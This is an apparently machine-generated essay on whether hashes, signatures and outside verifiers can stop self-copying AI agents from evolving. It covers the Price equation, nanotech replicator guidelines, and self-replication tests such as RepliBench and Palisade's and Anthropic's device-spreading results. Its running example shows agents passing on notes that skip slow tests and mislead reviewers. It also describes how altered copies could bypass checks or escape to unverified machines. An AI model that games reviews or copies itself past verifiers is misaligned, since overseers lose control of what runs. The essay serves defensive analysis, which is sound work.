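# Preventing heritable variation among self-copying AI agents through integrity checks

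## How AI agents copy themselves, and what evolution requires

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and write files, run commands and call other programs. Agents can start further agents, and in tests some have installed a working model on another machine. Biologists have understood since Darwin that anything that copies itself with inherited differences can evolve by natural selection. This reasoning does not depend on cells or genes, so a population of agents that copied themselves imperfectly could come to consist of whichever variants spread best, even if nobody wanted those variants. Integrity checks are computer security tests used to distinguish exact copies from altered ones. How well they can prevent evolution depends on what agents pass on when they copy themselves and on who can reject altered copies.

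### A coding agent and its copies

Suppose a software company sets a coding agent to repair a program with two hundred failing tests. One instance would need days, so the agent starts four copies of itself and assigns fifty tests to each. Every copy receives the same weights, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Each copy also receives a prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions and a paragraph about the copy's fifty tests, which the parent agent wrote for that copy alone. The parent also hands over its notes on the program, such as which modules break easily and which fixes failed last week. The copy also gets the parent's tools and the scaffold, the software that feeds the model input, runs its tool calls and stores its results.

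The copies inherit all of this except the paragraph about the fifty tests, which has no use once the tests pass. The weights are copied unchanged because no agent in the example edits them. The notes do change, because they are the agent's memory and a memory that never changed would be worthless. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes memory as the way Claude, the company's model, learns from experience. It also describes a process named "dreaming" that helps to organise the stored material and correct mistakes in it.

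Suppose one of the four copies finds it can skip the slowest tests and still get its work past the reviewers, and it adds a line to its notes recommending this. Any agent that later starts from those notes will probably skip the slow tests too and pass the line on to its own copies, even though the weights are still bit-for-bit identical.

Many other differences between the four copies vanish when they shut down. Language models choose each word partly at random, so two copies with the same inputs will write different code, and one may run on a faster machine. Such differences become heritable only if an agent or the scaffold stores them somewhere that the next copy will read.

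The founder is the agent that the company approved at the start, and a lineage is the founder and all its descendants. A copy is a new instance meant to be identical to its parent. A successor is a new agent that its parent builds, configures or trains, and it may differ from the parent by design.

### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) adopts the usual requirements for Darwinian evolution: reproduction, heritable variation, and differences in reproductive success. To evolve, a population that already reproduces must meet three conditions: its members differ in their traits (variation), offspring resemble their parents in those traits (inheritance), and the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves (unequal reproduction).

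The coding agent can meet all three without intending to spread. Suppose the company's scheduling software gives more work, and therefore more copies, to agents that finish quickly. In each round, an agent whose notes include a line recommending that slow tests be skipped leaves three copies, and an agent without that line leaves two. If one agent in ten carries the line at the start, the ratio of carriers to the rest after *n* rounds is (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ. Carriers make up 46 percent of the population after five rounds and more than 86 percent after ten, even though nobody at the company chose this.

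The share of carriers stops growing if any one of the conditions is removed. If every agent has the same notes, no agent gets extra copies because of them. If the company wipes the notes at each handover, every round begins with no carriers. If the scheduler allots two copies to every agent, the share of carriers stays near one in ten, apart from random changes.

A trait can still spread or disappear by chance. If the company has room for only ten agents and picks at random which ones to copy, the line about slow tests may die out or may end up in every agent's notes. In the standard models of population genetics, the probability that a trait with no effect on reproduction takes over equals its present share, here one in ten. Small losses can also accumulate along a single line of descent, for example if each agent shortens its parent's notes and drops a caveat. Both are examples of drift,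 which is change that accumulates in a lineage without being favoured by selection. Selection is the spread of traits whose carriers leave more copies than others do.

Selection is more worrying than drift for anyone trying to keep agents under control. Drift has no direction, and in working software it will more often break something than improve it. Selection pushes a lineage towards whatever gets agents copied, which in the example is work that looks finished to a reviewer. But both require some agents to carry a trait that others lack, so a check that kept every copy exact would stop both.

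### Ways for an agent to reproduce

Hintze sorts the ways a language model can reproduce by what the offspring inherits, where variation comes from and what resources a copy requires. The table applies the same scheme to agents and includes two common ways of reproducing that don't change the weights.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring receives | Where differences can arise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
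| Copying the weight file | The weights, bit for bit, with whatever prompt and notes go along | In the prompt and notes, not in the weights | A file copy |
| Starting an instance through a provider | The name of a model, with a prompt, notes and tools | In the prompt and notes, or in the model that the provider runs under that name | A request over the network |
| Configuring a new agent | A model, prompt, memory and tools of the parent's choosing | In every choice the parent makes | A request and some writing |
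| Fine-tuning a copy | The parent's weights after further training, and the training text | In the text and in the training run | One fine-tuning run |
| Training a new model on the parent's output | Whatever the new model learns from that output | In random errors in the output and gaps in the learning | A full training run |

A language model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, but an agent with access to a file system can copy the file that holds them. Hintze credits other researchers with showing this in 2024. Hintze argues that because such copies are perfect, a model that reproduces only in this way does not evolve.

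Many agents have no access to their weight file. A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, and the agent requests another instance much as any customer would. The coding agent probably makes its four copies this way. It can neither alter the weights nor confirm which weights the provider has loaded. If the agent also writes a new prompt, picks a cheaper model for the easy repairs or withholds some tools, it has configured a successor.

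Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, is meant to change its weights. Training a new model on the parent's output produces an entirely new set of weights. Hintze used related methods to get very small language models to reproduce and evolve, but judges that replicating a large model by having it teach its offspring is currently technically and economically infeasible. Some developers still expect AI to take over building its successors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describing a near future in which each version of Claude could build the next with no human involved.

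Hintze argues that an agent can reproduce itself even if it needs a provider's servers or a company's training cluster, because no known organism reproduces entirely on its own. A virus, for example, carries its own genetic information but relies on the host cell's machinery to copy it, and viruses still evolve. The three conditions for evolution also do not depend on who owns the copying equipment.

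### How far self-copying has come

The coding agent copies itself with its owner's permission. Safety researchers have mostly tested whether agents can spread to machines without anyone's permission. Several AI developers list that ability among the most serious risks in their guidelines.

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that tests four abilities: obtaining resources, extracting model weights from a developer, replicating onto new computers, and remaining there for long periods. They found no credible threat of self-replication from the leading models of the time, though the models succeeded on many of the components and were improving fast. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to replicate onto it and keep their access. The institute warned that a model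 that passed every component might still fail at the whole sequence.

A year later, agents could carry out the whole sequence, at least in staged settings. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, had agents break into computers and set up a working model there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in twelve months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's leading models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. These agents installed a different model rather than themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not face this obstacle. One of them, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India and left a working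 copy in each country, according to The Decoder. Each hop took about 50 minutes on average. In June 2026 another team demonstrated a self-spreading program built around a freely available model. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that the program was confined to an isolated virtual environment.

The most detailed results date from October 2026 and concern small models on cheap hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe Anthropic's tests of whether a model could spread among household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger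 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole sequence of finding other machines, copying the files across and starting a working model on each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the fifth, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

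In a separate test, the researchers themselves spread a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model generated 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, so a thousand-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

The machines in the eight-machine test were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out. It installed an older model with 8 billion parameters on each machine. The targets required no login, so Zhou and Freeman regard the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate, but call this a rough estimate. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software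 had launched the programs and that the programs had orders to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote in a post that Nolan quotes.

Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Palisade's run with Qwen comes closer to self-copying, because Qwen both did the work and was the model copied. Neither test shows a lineage that could survive for long against people trying to remove it.

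A smaller finding from the Anthropic tests matters more for the question of evolution. The researchers let a model with 9 billion parameters leave notes for later instances about what had gone wrong when it tried to set up a model on unfamiliar hardware. The first generation succeeded 45 percent of the time. 华尔街见闻 reports that success rose to between 61 and 84 percent over six generations, with no retraining of the weights. The site likens this to Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

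That is heritable variation in an ability that copying depends on. It is not yet natural selection, because the later generations improved by learning from the earlier ones and no rival lineages competed for machines. If many lineages spread at once, each with its own notes, those with better notes would set up more copies, which would also meet the third condition. Comparing the weights of the first and last generations would have shown no difference.

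### Hashes and signatures

Someone has to recognise an altered copy before they can refuse it. Weight files can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and comparing two of them number by number requires a trusted original every time. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, avoids this because it changes if any bit of the file changes.

A toy example shows how a hash can reveal a change in a model with only four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5. The hash function multiplies each weight by its position in the list and adds the results: 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136. It then divides the sum by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4, as the hash. If someone changes the 30 to 31, the sum becomes 139 and the hash becomes 7.

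The toy hash is easy to cheat, because changing the first two weights to 14 and 6 also gives a sum of 136 and a hash of 4. Real hash functions scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello".

A hash on its own is weak protection because whoever swaps the file can swap the published hash too. A cryptographic signature addresses this weakness by letting the holder of a secret key vouch for a given hash. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the developer of the four-weight model publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the hash 4, the developer raises it to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature,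 which is distributed with the file.

Anyone can check the file without knowing the secret. The recipient computes the file's hash, which is 4, then raises the signature to the published power, 16³ = 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is also 4, so this is the file the developer signed. The altered file's hash is 7, which does not match. A forger would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 7. Trial and error soon finds one when the numbers are this small (28 works), but real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, which makes such a search infeasible.

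A valid signature shows that the key's holder vouched for exactly these bytes. It isn't evidence that the model behaves well, and it covers only the files that were hashed. If the company signs only its coding agent's weights, the line about skipping slow tests still passes from copy to copy, and every signature remains valid.

Two other tools provide information that a signature does not. A reproducible build produces the same bytes whenever anyone repeats it from the same recorded inputs, so outsiders can confirm where a file came from. Attestation is a signed report from a machine's hardware of the software and data the machine has loaded.

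All of these tools need a verifier, the party or device that runs the check and can refuse whatever fails. In the company's data centre, the server that starts new agents can be the verifier, because no copy runs until that server loads it. On a stranger's TV box, the agent that installs the copy also decides whether to check it.

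## The argument that checked copies cannot evolve

The idea of stopping evolution by checking copies is older than language models. Engineers worked it out for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines smaller than a living cell would build things atom by atom. In the early proposals these machines would also copy themselves, which led people to worry about "grey goo", a swarm of replicators that consumes everything around it. Evolution would make this worse, because a safety feature that slowed copying would last only until some variant lost it. Several engineers therefore looked for machines that could copy themselves but not evolve, and they settled on the rule that a copy with any error must not work.

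### Brittle machines

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, thought that mechanical replicators would not evolve easily even if nobody took precautions. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) reproduces his summary of the argument. Evolution changes a design in small, uncoordinated steps, and the design has to work and compete after each one. If a mutation lengthens an animal's leg bone, the muscles, skin and blood vessels grow to fit. But a machine with one longer shaft usually jams, because nobody has moved the bearing. An engineer can change the shaft, bearing and housing together, and can pass through intermediate designs that would never run. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's conclusion that a replicator capable of evolving would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

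This argument has some experimental support. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben's plan for keeping self-replicating machines on the Moon under control, cites work in Avida, a computer world populated by self-copying programs. Copying alone did not guarantee evolution there. A program cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying itself.

But not every machine is that fragile. A reader of the Futurismic post replied that some computer programs keep working fairly well after random deletions from their source code. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* raises a more serious objection, that mutations change the instructions rather than the finished machine. If the instructions are compact enough, changing one bit might widen a pipe along with all its fittings, valves and supports. Workable designs would then be only a few mutations apart, even though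 the machine itself is brittle.

Language models are closer to organisms than to Drexler's machines because they often tolerate small changes. Developers routinely round a model's weights to fewer bits (quantization) so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and the model still works. Formation Research, a group that studies how AI could make bad states of society permanent, notes that adding random noise to the weights during training can make models more robust. A slightly damaged weight file will therefore often still run. Drexler's exception for engineers also applies, since an agent that can program can change its successor's prompt, tools and scaffold together so that they still fit. AI agents will therefore be brittle only if someone deliberately makes them so.

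### Making every error fatal

In March 1991, members of an online nanotechnology group were debating a machine designed to prevent mutation. One of them recalled that Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had helped invent modern cryptography, had suggested encrypting the replicators' genes. Schneider (1991), in *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, called this an elegant solution and preferred it to comparing several copies of the instructions.

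The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, turned the suggestion into a formal recommendation in guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. Version 3.7, published in 2000, discourages evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and calls for all replicated information to be free of errors. Under these guidelines, a device that carries its own building instructions should encrypt them "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

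The toy version of RSA, with its numbers 33, 3 and 7, illustrates the effect. Suppose one instruction in the blueprint is the number 4. To encrypt it, the designer raises it to the third power, divides by 33 and stores the remainder, 31, in the device. To recover the instruction, the device raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. If radiation flips the last bit of the stored number, 31 (11111 in binary) becomes 30 (11110), and the same calculation gives 24. Without encryption, flipping the last bit would have turned the 4 into a 5, a neighbouring instruction that might still build something useful.

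To meet the guideline, a cipher would have to mix the entire blueprint so that one wrong bit ruins all of it. Many common ciphers confine the effect of a wrong bit to a small block of the message, and some leave just one bit wrong after decryption, which is no better than no encryption.

Freitas and Merkle describe a more direct method. The replication program computes a checksum, a short number derived from the instructions, and treats it as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, construction halts, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. Comparing hashes before starting a copy of an agent works the same way. The checksum has an advantage over encryption because it stops the faulty machine before anyone uses material to build it.

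Both methods were designed mainly to protect against accidental changes. A device that decrypts its own blueprint must contain the decryption key, and a device that checks itself must contain the checking program. Radiation is very unlikely to alter a blueprint and also change the stored checksum to match, but an agent that can write code could do both with one command. A signature is harder to forge because the agent does not have the secret key. Even then, an altered copy can skip a check that it is supposed to run on itself, so the verifier has to be outside the copy.

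Nanotechnologists also considered removing the blueprint from the device. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes a "broadcast architecture", in which a central transmitter sends encrypted instructions to machines that store none. A parent then has no blueprint to pass on. Similarly, an agent that asks a provider for another instance has no weights to pass on, because they never leave the provider's servers. By then much of the field had lost interest in free-living replicators. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* reports the argument that factories of molecular machines do not need to be able to replicate themselves or undergo small mutations.

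### The Price equation

Whether exact copying stops evolution completely, or only slows it, is something arithmetic can settle. The programmer Perry Metzger had predicted that evolution would continue wherever actors compete for limited resources and pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that this leaves out the strength of the pressure, which may be close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is better known for writing about the dangers of AI, based the reply on an equation that George Price had published in 1970. Its full form is:

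ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the value of some trait in one parent. For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0.
- w is the number of copies that this parent leaves.
- d is the average value of the trait among the parent's copies, minus the parent's own value. If every copy matches the parent, d is 0.
- Z and W are the averages of z and w over all parents, and ΔZ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next.
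- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals the average of w × z minus W × Z. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies.
- E(w × d) is the average of w × d over all parents.

The equation follows from counting copies. Each parent contributes w copies whose average trait is z + d, so the next generation's average is the average of w × (z + d), divided by W. Subtracting Z and separating the part with z from the part with d gives the two terms. The covariance term measures unequal reproduction, and the transmission term, E(w × d) / W, measures how copies differ from their parents. Yudkowsky gives the short form with only the covariance term, and mentions that it needs a correction when, for example, better food makes a whole generation taller.

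If one in ten of the software company's coding agents carries the line about slow tests, and each carrier leaves three copies while each of the others leaves two, then W is 2.1 and Z is 0.1. The average of w × z is 0.3, so the covariance is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. Dividing by 2.1 gives 0.043, so the carriers' share rises from 10 percent to 14.3 percent in one round. If one in ten of the carriers' copies loses the line, d is −0.1 for carriers and the transmission term is −0.014, so the share rises only to 12.9 percent.

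If every agent is an exact copy of one founder, all the parents have the same z. The covariance between w and z is therefore zero, even if one agent leaves a thousand copies and the rest leave none. All the copies match their parents, so d is 0 and the transmission term is also zero. ΔZ is then zero in this generation and every later one. The result covers drift as well as selection, because w counts the copies a parent actually leaves, whether through merit or luck.

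The argument is mathematically sound, but it applies only to traits that the exact copy determines. If a check covers an agent's weights but not its notes, both terms are zero for the weights but can still be large for the notes.

Yudkowsky adds that even a population with some variation may evolve very little. To produce complex adaptations, selection must act on the same inherited differences over many generations. Companies compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations. DNA is copied with only about one error per hundred million bases, which lets an advantage build up over millions of generations.

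Digital copying is far more faithful than DNA replication, which works against the defender once an unwanted variant has got in, because its copies will not revert towards the founder. A check that catches most alterations reduces the supply of new variants, but any variant it misses keeps its full advantage. The claim that checked copies cannot evolve holds only for a check that catches practically every alteration.

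### Selection among approved versions

Exact copying always removes the transmission term, but it removes the covariance term only if all the founders are the same. Suppose the company has signed two versions of its coding agent. Version B makes up 1 percent of the population and leaves 10 percent more copies per round than version A, perhaps because the scheduler scores its reports higher. The ratio of B to A after *n* rounds is (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ, so B becomes the majority after 49 rounds, even though every copy passes every check. If the agents copy themselves every hour, that takes about two days.

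Freitas and Merkle use a distinction from evolutionary theory that covers this case. Replicators that multiply and resemble their parents, but never vary, are "units of selection". They become "units of evolution" only if inheritance is sometimes inexact. Among a fixed set of signed versions, selection can make one version more common but cannot produce new ones, and it stops once that version has replaced the others.

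This limits the danger, but less so if the company's safety tests missed some difference between A and B, since selection would favour whichever version got more copies, even if it got them by misleading reviewers. The company can avoid this by running only one version at a time or by fixing each version's share in advance. It also has to be careful about what it signs next, because if it keeps approving whichever variant has spread best, new variation enters through the signing process even though every signature is valid.

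### How many errors a hash would miss

Random damage is the kind of variation the nanotechnologists feared most, and it is easy to estimate for a weight file. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. If copying introduces one undetected error per 10¹⁵ bits, each copy contains 0.00112 errors on average. About 1,100 of every million copies made directly from the original would then be altered.

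The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. Ellery and Eiben consider one error in 10¹⁵ bits a desirable target for their lunar machines and say that space systems can routinely achieve one in 10⁹. At one error in 10⁹ bits, every copy of the weight file would contain more than a thousand errors.

Unchecked errors also accumulate if copies are themselves copied. Doubling the population 20 times from one agent gives slightly more than a million agents, which are on average ten copying steps from the founder. About 11,700 of them would be altered instead of 1,100, because each altered copy passes its error on.

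With a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, an altered file passes the check only if its hash happens to match the original's, which has a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. The chance that any of the 1,100 altered copies passes is about 10⁻⁷⁴. The server discards any copy that fails and copies the file again, so no altered copy becomes a parent.

This small probability covers only failures of the hash. The checking software may also have a bug, or the server may load the model before the check has finished. If a fault makes the verifier skip one check in a million, about one altered copy will get through for every 900 million copies made. That is still rare, but it is more than 60 orders of magnitude more likely than a hash failure. Improving the verifier would therefore prevent more altered copies than strengthening the hash.

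Ellery and Eiben are more pessimistic about error correction. They think some evolutionary divergence is inevitable in a growing population of machines and suggest that error-correcting codes may only slow evolution, so they add further defences, such as making the machines depend on salt from Earth. Their caution makes sense for hardware that has to repair its own instructions on the Moon, but random errors are close to a solved problem for a weight file that a data centre can discard and copy again.

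Random copying errors would probably drive little evolution even without integrity checks. A single wrong bit among 1.12 trillion will usually have no noticeable effect, and any effect is more likely to be harmful than helpful. Even a helpful mutation usually dies out by chance while it is rare. By the rule of thumb that Yudkowsky uses, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of taking over. Deliberate changes are a much more plausible source of variation among agents. A hash detects these equally well, as long as whoever makes the change cannot also replace the hash or bypass the verifier. Existing signing tools supply the hashes and signatures. Experiments with language models that reproduce are relevant to how much variation evolution needs.

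### Goals that last for millions of years

The most ambitious version of the argument is about goals. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

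The argument begins with storage. An institution could write down its values in great detail, or preserve whole artificial minds that know how to apply them. It would protect these files with error correction, which repairs damage, whereas a hash only detects it. The simplest method keeps three copies of every bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping before the next vote, and the flips are independent, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip before the same vote, which has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁸. Adding more copies reduces the risk exponentially, and more efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

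Errors can occur in calculations as well as in stored files. The institution again guards against them by repetition, running each part of a computation on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. A computation of *n* steps then needs about *n* × log *n* steps, so even enormous computations become only a few dozen times longer, give or take a constant factor.

These methods assume that errors are independent, but an earthquake that destroys a data centre destroys every copy in it at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information.

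Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a conditional claim about what is feasible. Someone must first work out how to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably, and the institution must be powerful enough to stop rivals from interfering. They consider the claim about preserving information solid and the claim about keeping AI systems faithful to their goals less certain. That difference is justified, because copying a file exactly is much easier than predicting what a mind will do after it has learned something new.

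### Faults outside the instructions

A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way. It can spread through a brain, and from one animal to another, without any change in DNA. Nanotechnologists saw that machines might have an equivalent. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, on a robot arm whose construction error makes it build more arms with the same error. The fault is heritable even though the blueprint remains perfect. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem and named it after prions.

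In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky replies that such faults would have little effect on reproduction. The essay imagines a device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a variant that needs 999.99999 seconds because it leaves out one atom. Covariance depends on the size of the differences as well as on how consistently they go together, so tiny differences in copying speed produce almost no selection. The variant would need 100 million generations, or more than 3,000 years, to double its numbers relative to the others. Replicators that double every 1,000 seconds would run out of material long before that, because the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms and even single-atom devices would use them all up after about 166 doublings. Once the material is gone, evolution can continue only if old devices keep dying to make room for new ones.

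This is a good reply for diamond-hard machines, in which almost no faults could be useful, but it fails for AI agents. In Anthropic's tests with household devices, inherited notes alone made a small model much better at setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware. An advantage of that size could spread in a few rounds. A population of agents also doesn't fill up and stop changing, because instances constantly shut down and free computing power for new ones.

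Freitas and Merkle anticipated this in general terms. Among the properties that make a replicator less safe, they list the ability to gather information from more diverse sources and the ability to pass more versatile memory to offspring. Agents that hand down prompts and notes do both. The best reply available today is to find every channel through which copies inherit anything, then check or wipe each one. The argument from the Price equation then still holds, but the verifier has to do far more than compare two weight files.

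### One mutation may be enough

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that danger does not require complex adaptation. If nanorobots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, a single mutation that disables this circuit would produce a lineage that never stops copying, without any further evolution. If that lineage doubled every hour, one robot would become more than a million in 20 hours.

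The objection succeeds against the part of the essay that relies on evolution being slow, but it does much less damage to the case for checking copies. A verifier that uses hashes to refuse every altered copy will refuse a mutation that is disastrous at once as well as one that begins a long chain of improvements. Random errors would also rarely disable the stopping rule. If the rule takes up 10,000 bits and damage to any one of them disables it, the assumed error rate gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that this happens anywhere in a million copies. That estimate does not apply to an agent that deletes the rule deliberately.

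Requiring permission to copy is therefore safer than relying on a signal to stop. The nanorobots are dangerous because they keep copying when a circuit breaks, whereas a broken part leaves a machine idle if it needs the activation key that Freitas and Merkle describe. The software company can get the same protection by having its servers start a new agent only after an outside verifier has approved it. If the agent can start copies on a machine that doesn't require approval, the objection applies in full again.

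The commenter's other example involves no mutation. Among settlers spreading through space, a rare type present from the beginning could come to dominate the frontier by using up resources recklessly to expand faster. Exact copying would preserve that type's advantage, so it has to be excluded when the founders are chosen.

### Exact copies that learn

An exact copy starts with the same weights and memory as its parent, but it may soon change. The Forethought report notes that error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but does not prevent unwelcome changes that result from correct processing. A system that pursues goals in the real world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits. If its goals are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning may sometimes shift them. The meaning of a concept in the goal may also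 change as the system understands the world better.

Suppose the software company tells its agent to keep the program reliable. After months of recording which failures customers complain about, the agent may come to treat "reliable" as "free of complaints". The weights haven't changed, so their hashes still match. But if the agent passes its notes on to its copies, d in the Price equation is no longer zero.

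Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the neural network weights of their lunar machines so that the machines cannot learn. They acknowledge a "quandary", because each printed circuit is slightly different and needs some adjustment. Today's language models normally have fixed weights after training, but an agent with a memory can still learn.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer a better answer, in which the institution resets its systems to a well-tested state as often as it can. When a task needs long experience, systems with less exposure supervise the experienced ones and look for anything catastrophic. For an important decision, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original, gives them the facts in different orders and compares their judgments. A majority vote removes random drift. It does not help if the same information pushes every copy in the same direction, but a cautious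 institution could keep its systems away from that information.

The software company could do something similar on a small scale. It could wipe the notes after every job, but it would then have to learn again each time which modules break easily. Or it could have a fresh instance, started from the approved weights and prompt, read the notes and reject suspicious advice before a new copy receives them. This safeguard is weaker than a hash because the instance may misjudge the advice, but a hash can show only that the notes are unchanged, not whether they are harmless.

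### Mistakes that copying preserves

If checks work perfectly, they preserve the founder's faults as well as its virtues. A founder with a hidden tendency to mislead reviewers would pass it to a million exact copies, and no later generation would lose it by accident. Formation Research develops this worry from the Forethought report. Human dictatorships change when a leader dies and the successor is different. A digital ruler with good error correction would not change in this way, so a bad regime could last indefinitely.

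Formation Research suggests several remedies, including adding random noise to the ruler's weights, restarting it at regular intervals, and building it to accept correction from outside. Noise is the least attractive because, as the group admits, it would usually make the system less capable. In a population of self-copying agents, it would also bring back the variation that the checks were meant to remove. Restarting from the same faulty file erases what the system has learned but leaves the original fault in place.

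It is better to keep the copies exact and make the approval temporary. The Foresight guidelines recommend programming termination dates into devices. Ellery and Eiben mention a limit on the number of generations, modelled on the limit on how many times human cells can divide. A company could let its coding agent's approval expire after three months and then sign a corrected version. Exact copies make the correction easier, because a fault that testers find in one copy's weights is present in all of them. But the company can replace the faulty version only where it still controls the verifier.

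## Experiments with language models that reproduce

The Price equation describes how a population changes once its members differ. But a difference can spread only if the altered copy still works and can copy itself, and in most software it can't. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without evolving, and researchers who wanted programs to evolve had to invent computers on which errors do less damage. Language models are new in that they make copying errors themselves. Hintze let small language models reproduce, in some cases for 5,000 generations, and recorded what happened to the errors.

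### Why computer viruses have not evolved

Attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) write in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that, as far as anyone knows, people designed all of them, and point to the fragility of machine code. Programs for ordinary PC processors tolerate changes in only a fraction of a percent of their code. Experiments with artificial organisms suggest that evolution works best when 10 to 40 percent of mutations are neutral, meaning they leave the program working about as well as before.

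Neutral mutations matter because a useful change often takes several steps. Suppose an improvement needs three mutations and the program has to keep working after each one. If one mutation in 200 leaves it working, a lineage has a 1 in 8 million chance of surviving three random mutations. If one in four does, the chance is 1 in 64.

The known exceptions were accidents. Random damage to an unimportant part of CIH, a Windows 95 virus, produced a variant that still replicated. A bug in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, small programs stored inside documents, and created thousands of variants. Many of these could still spread because the original viruses contained instructions to continue after an error and needed only one intact command to replicate. More variants can survive when software tolerates errors, and language models tolerate many errors in their prompts, usually following an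 instruction despite a misspelling or a missing word.

### Tierra and Avida

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray describes a machine language designed to tolerate mutation. Its programs run only on a simulated computer, Tierra, partly so that they cannot escape. In ordinary machine code, a jump names an exact address, so one inserted instruction can send the processor to the wrong place. In Tierra, a jump names a short pattern, and the system searches nearby for its counterpart. The language also has 32 instructions, each five bits long, so flipping a bit always gives another valid instruction.

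Ray designed Tierra to introduce errors by flipping random bits in memory. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions, which evolved into tens of thousands of different self-copying programs. These included parasites that used other programs' copying code, hosts that were immune to them, and hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites.

Avida also depends on deliberate errors. Its programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, and the experimenter sets the probability that each copied instruction changes. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) notes that a faulty copying routine can cause further mutations, but that these are rare, often lethal, and easy for the experimenter to switch off.

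In an early experiment, described in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) trained a neural network to write out the code that trains it. The copies were exact, so nothing evolved. Schmidgall then made every program produce two offspring with random changes to their training settings, and limited the computer to 16 programs at a time, so that slow programs risked being overwritten before they finished copying themselves. Over the next 500 programs, the average time needed to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41.

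### Models rebuilt from a text

Hintze left the errors to the model. Each model in these experiments has a genome, which is a short text that it can recite and that is also a Python program. One generation works like this:

1. The laboratory software, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the genome as a program.
2. The program creates a small language model with random weights and trains it to recite the genome after the phrase "Let there be life!"
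3. The box gives the trained model this phrase and records what it writes, one character at a time.
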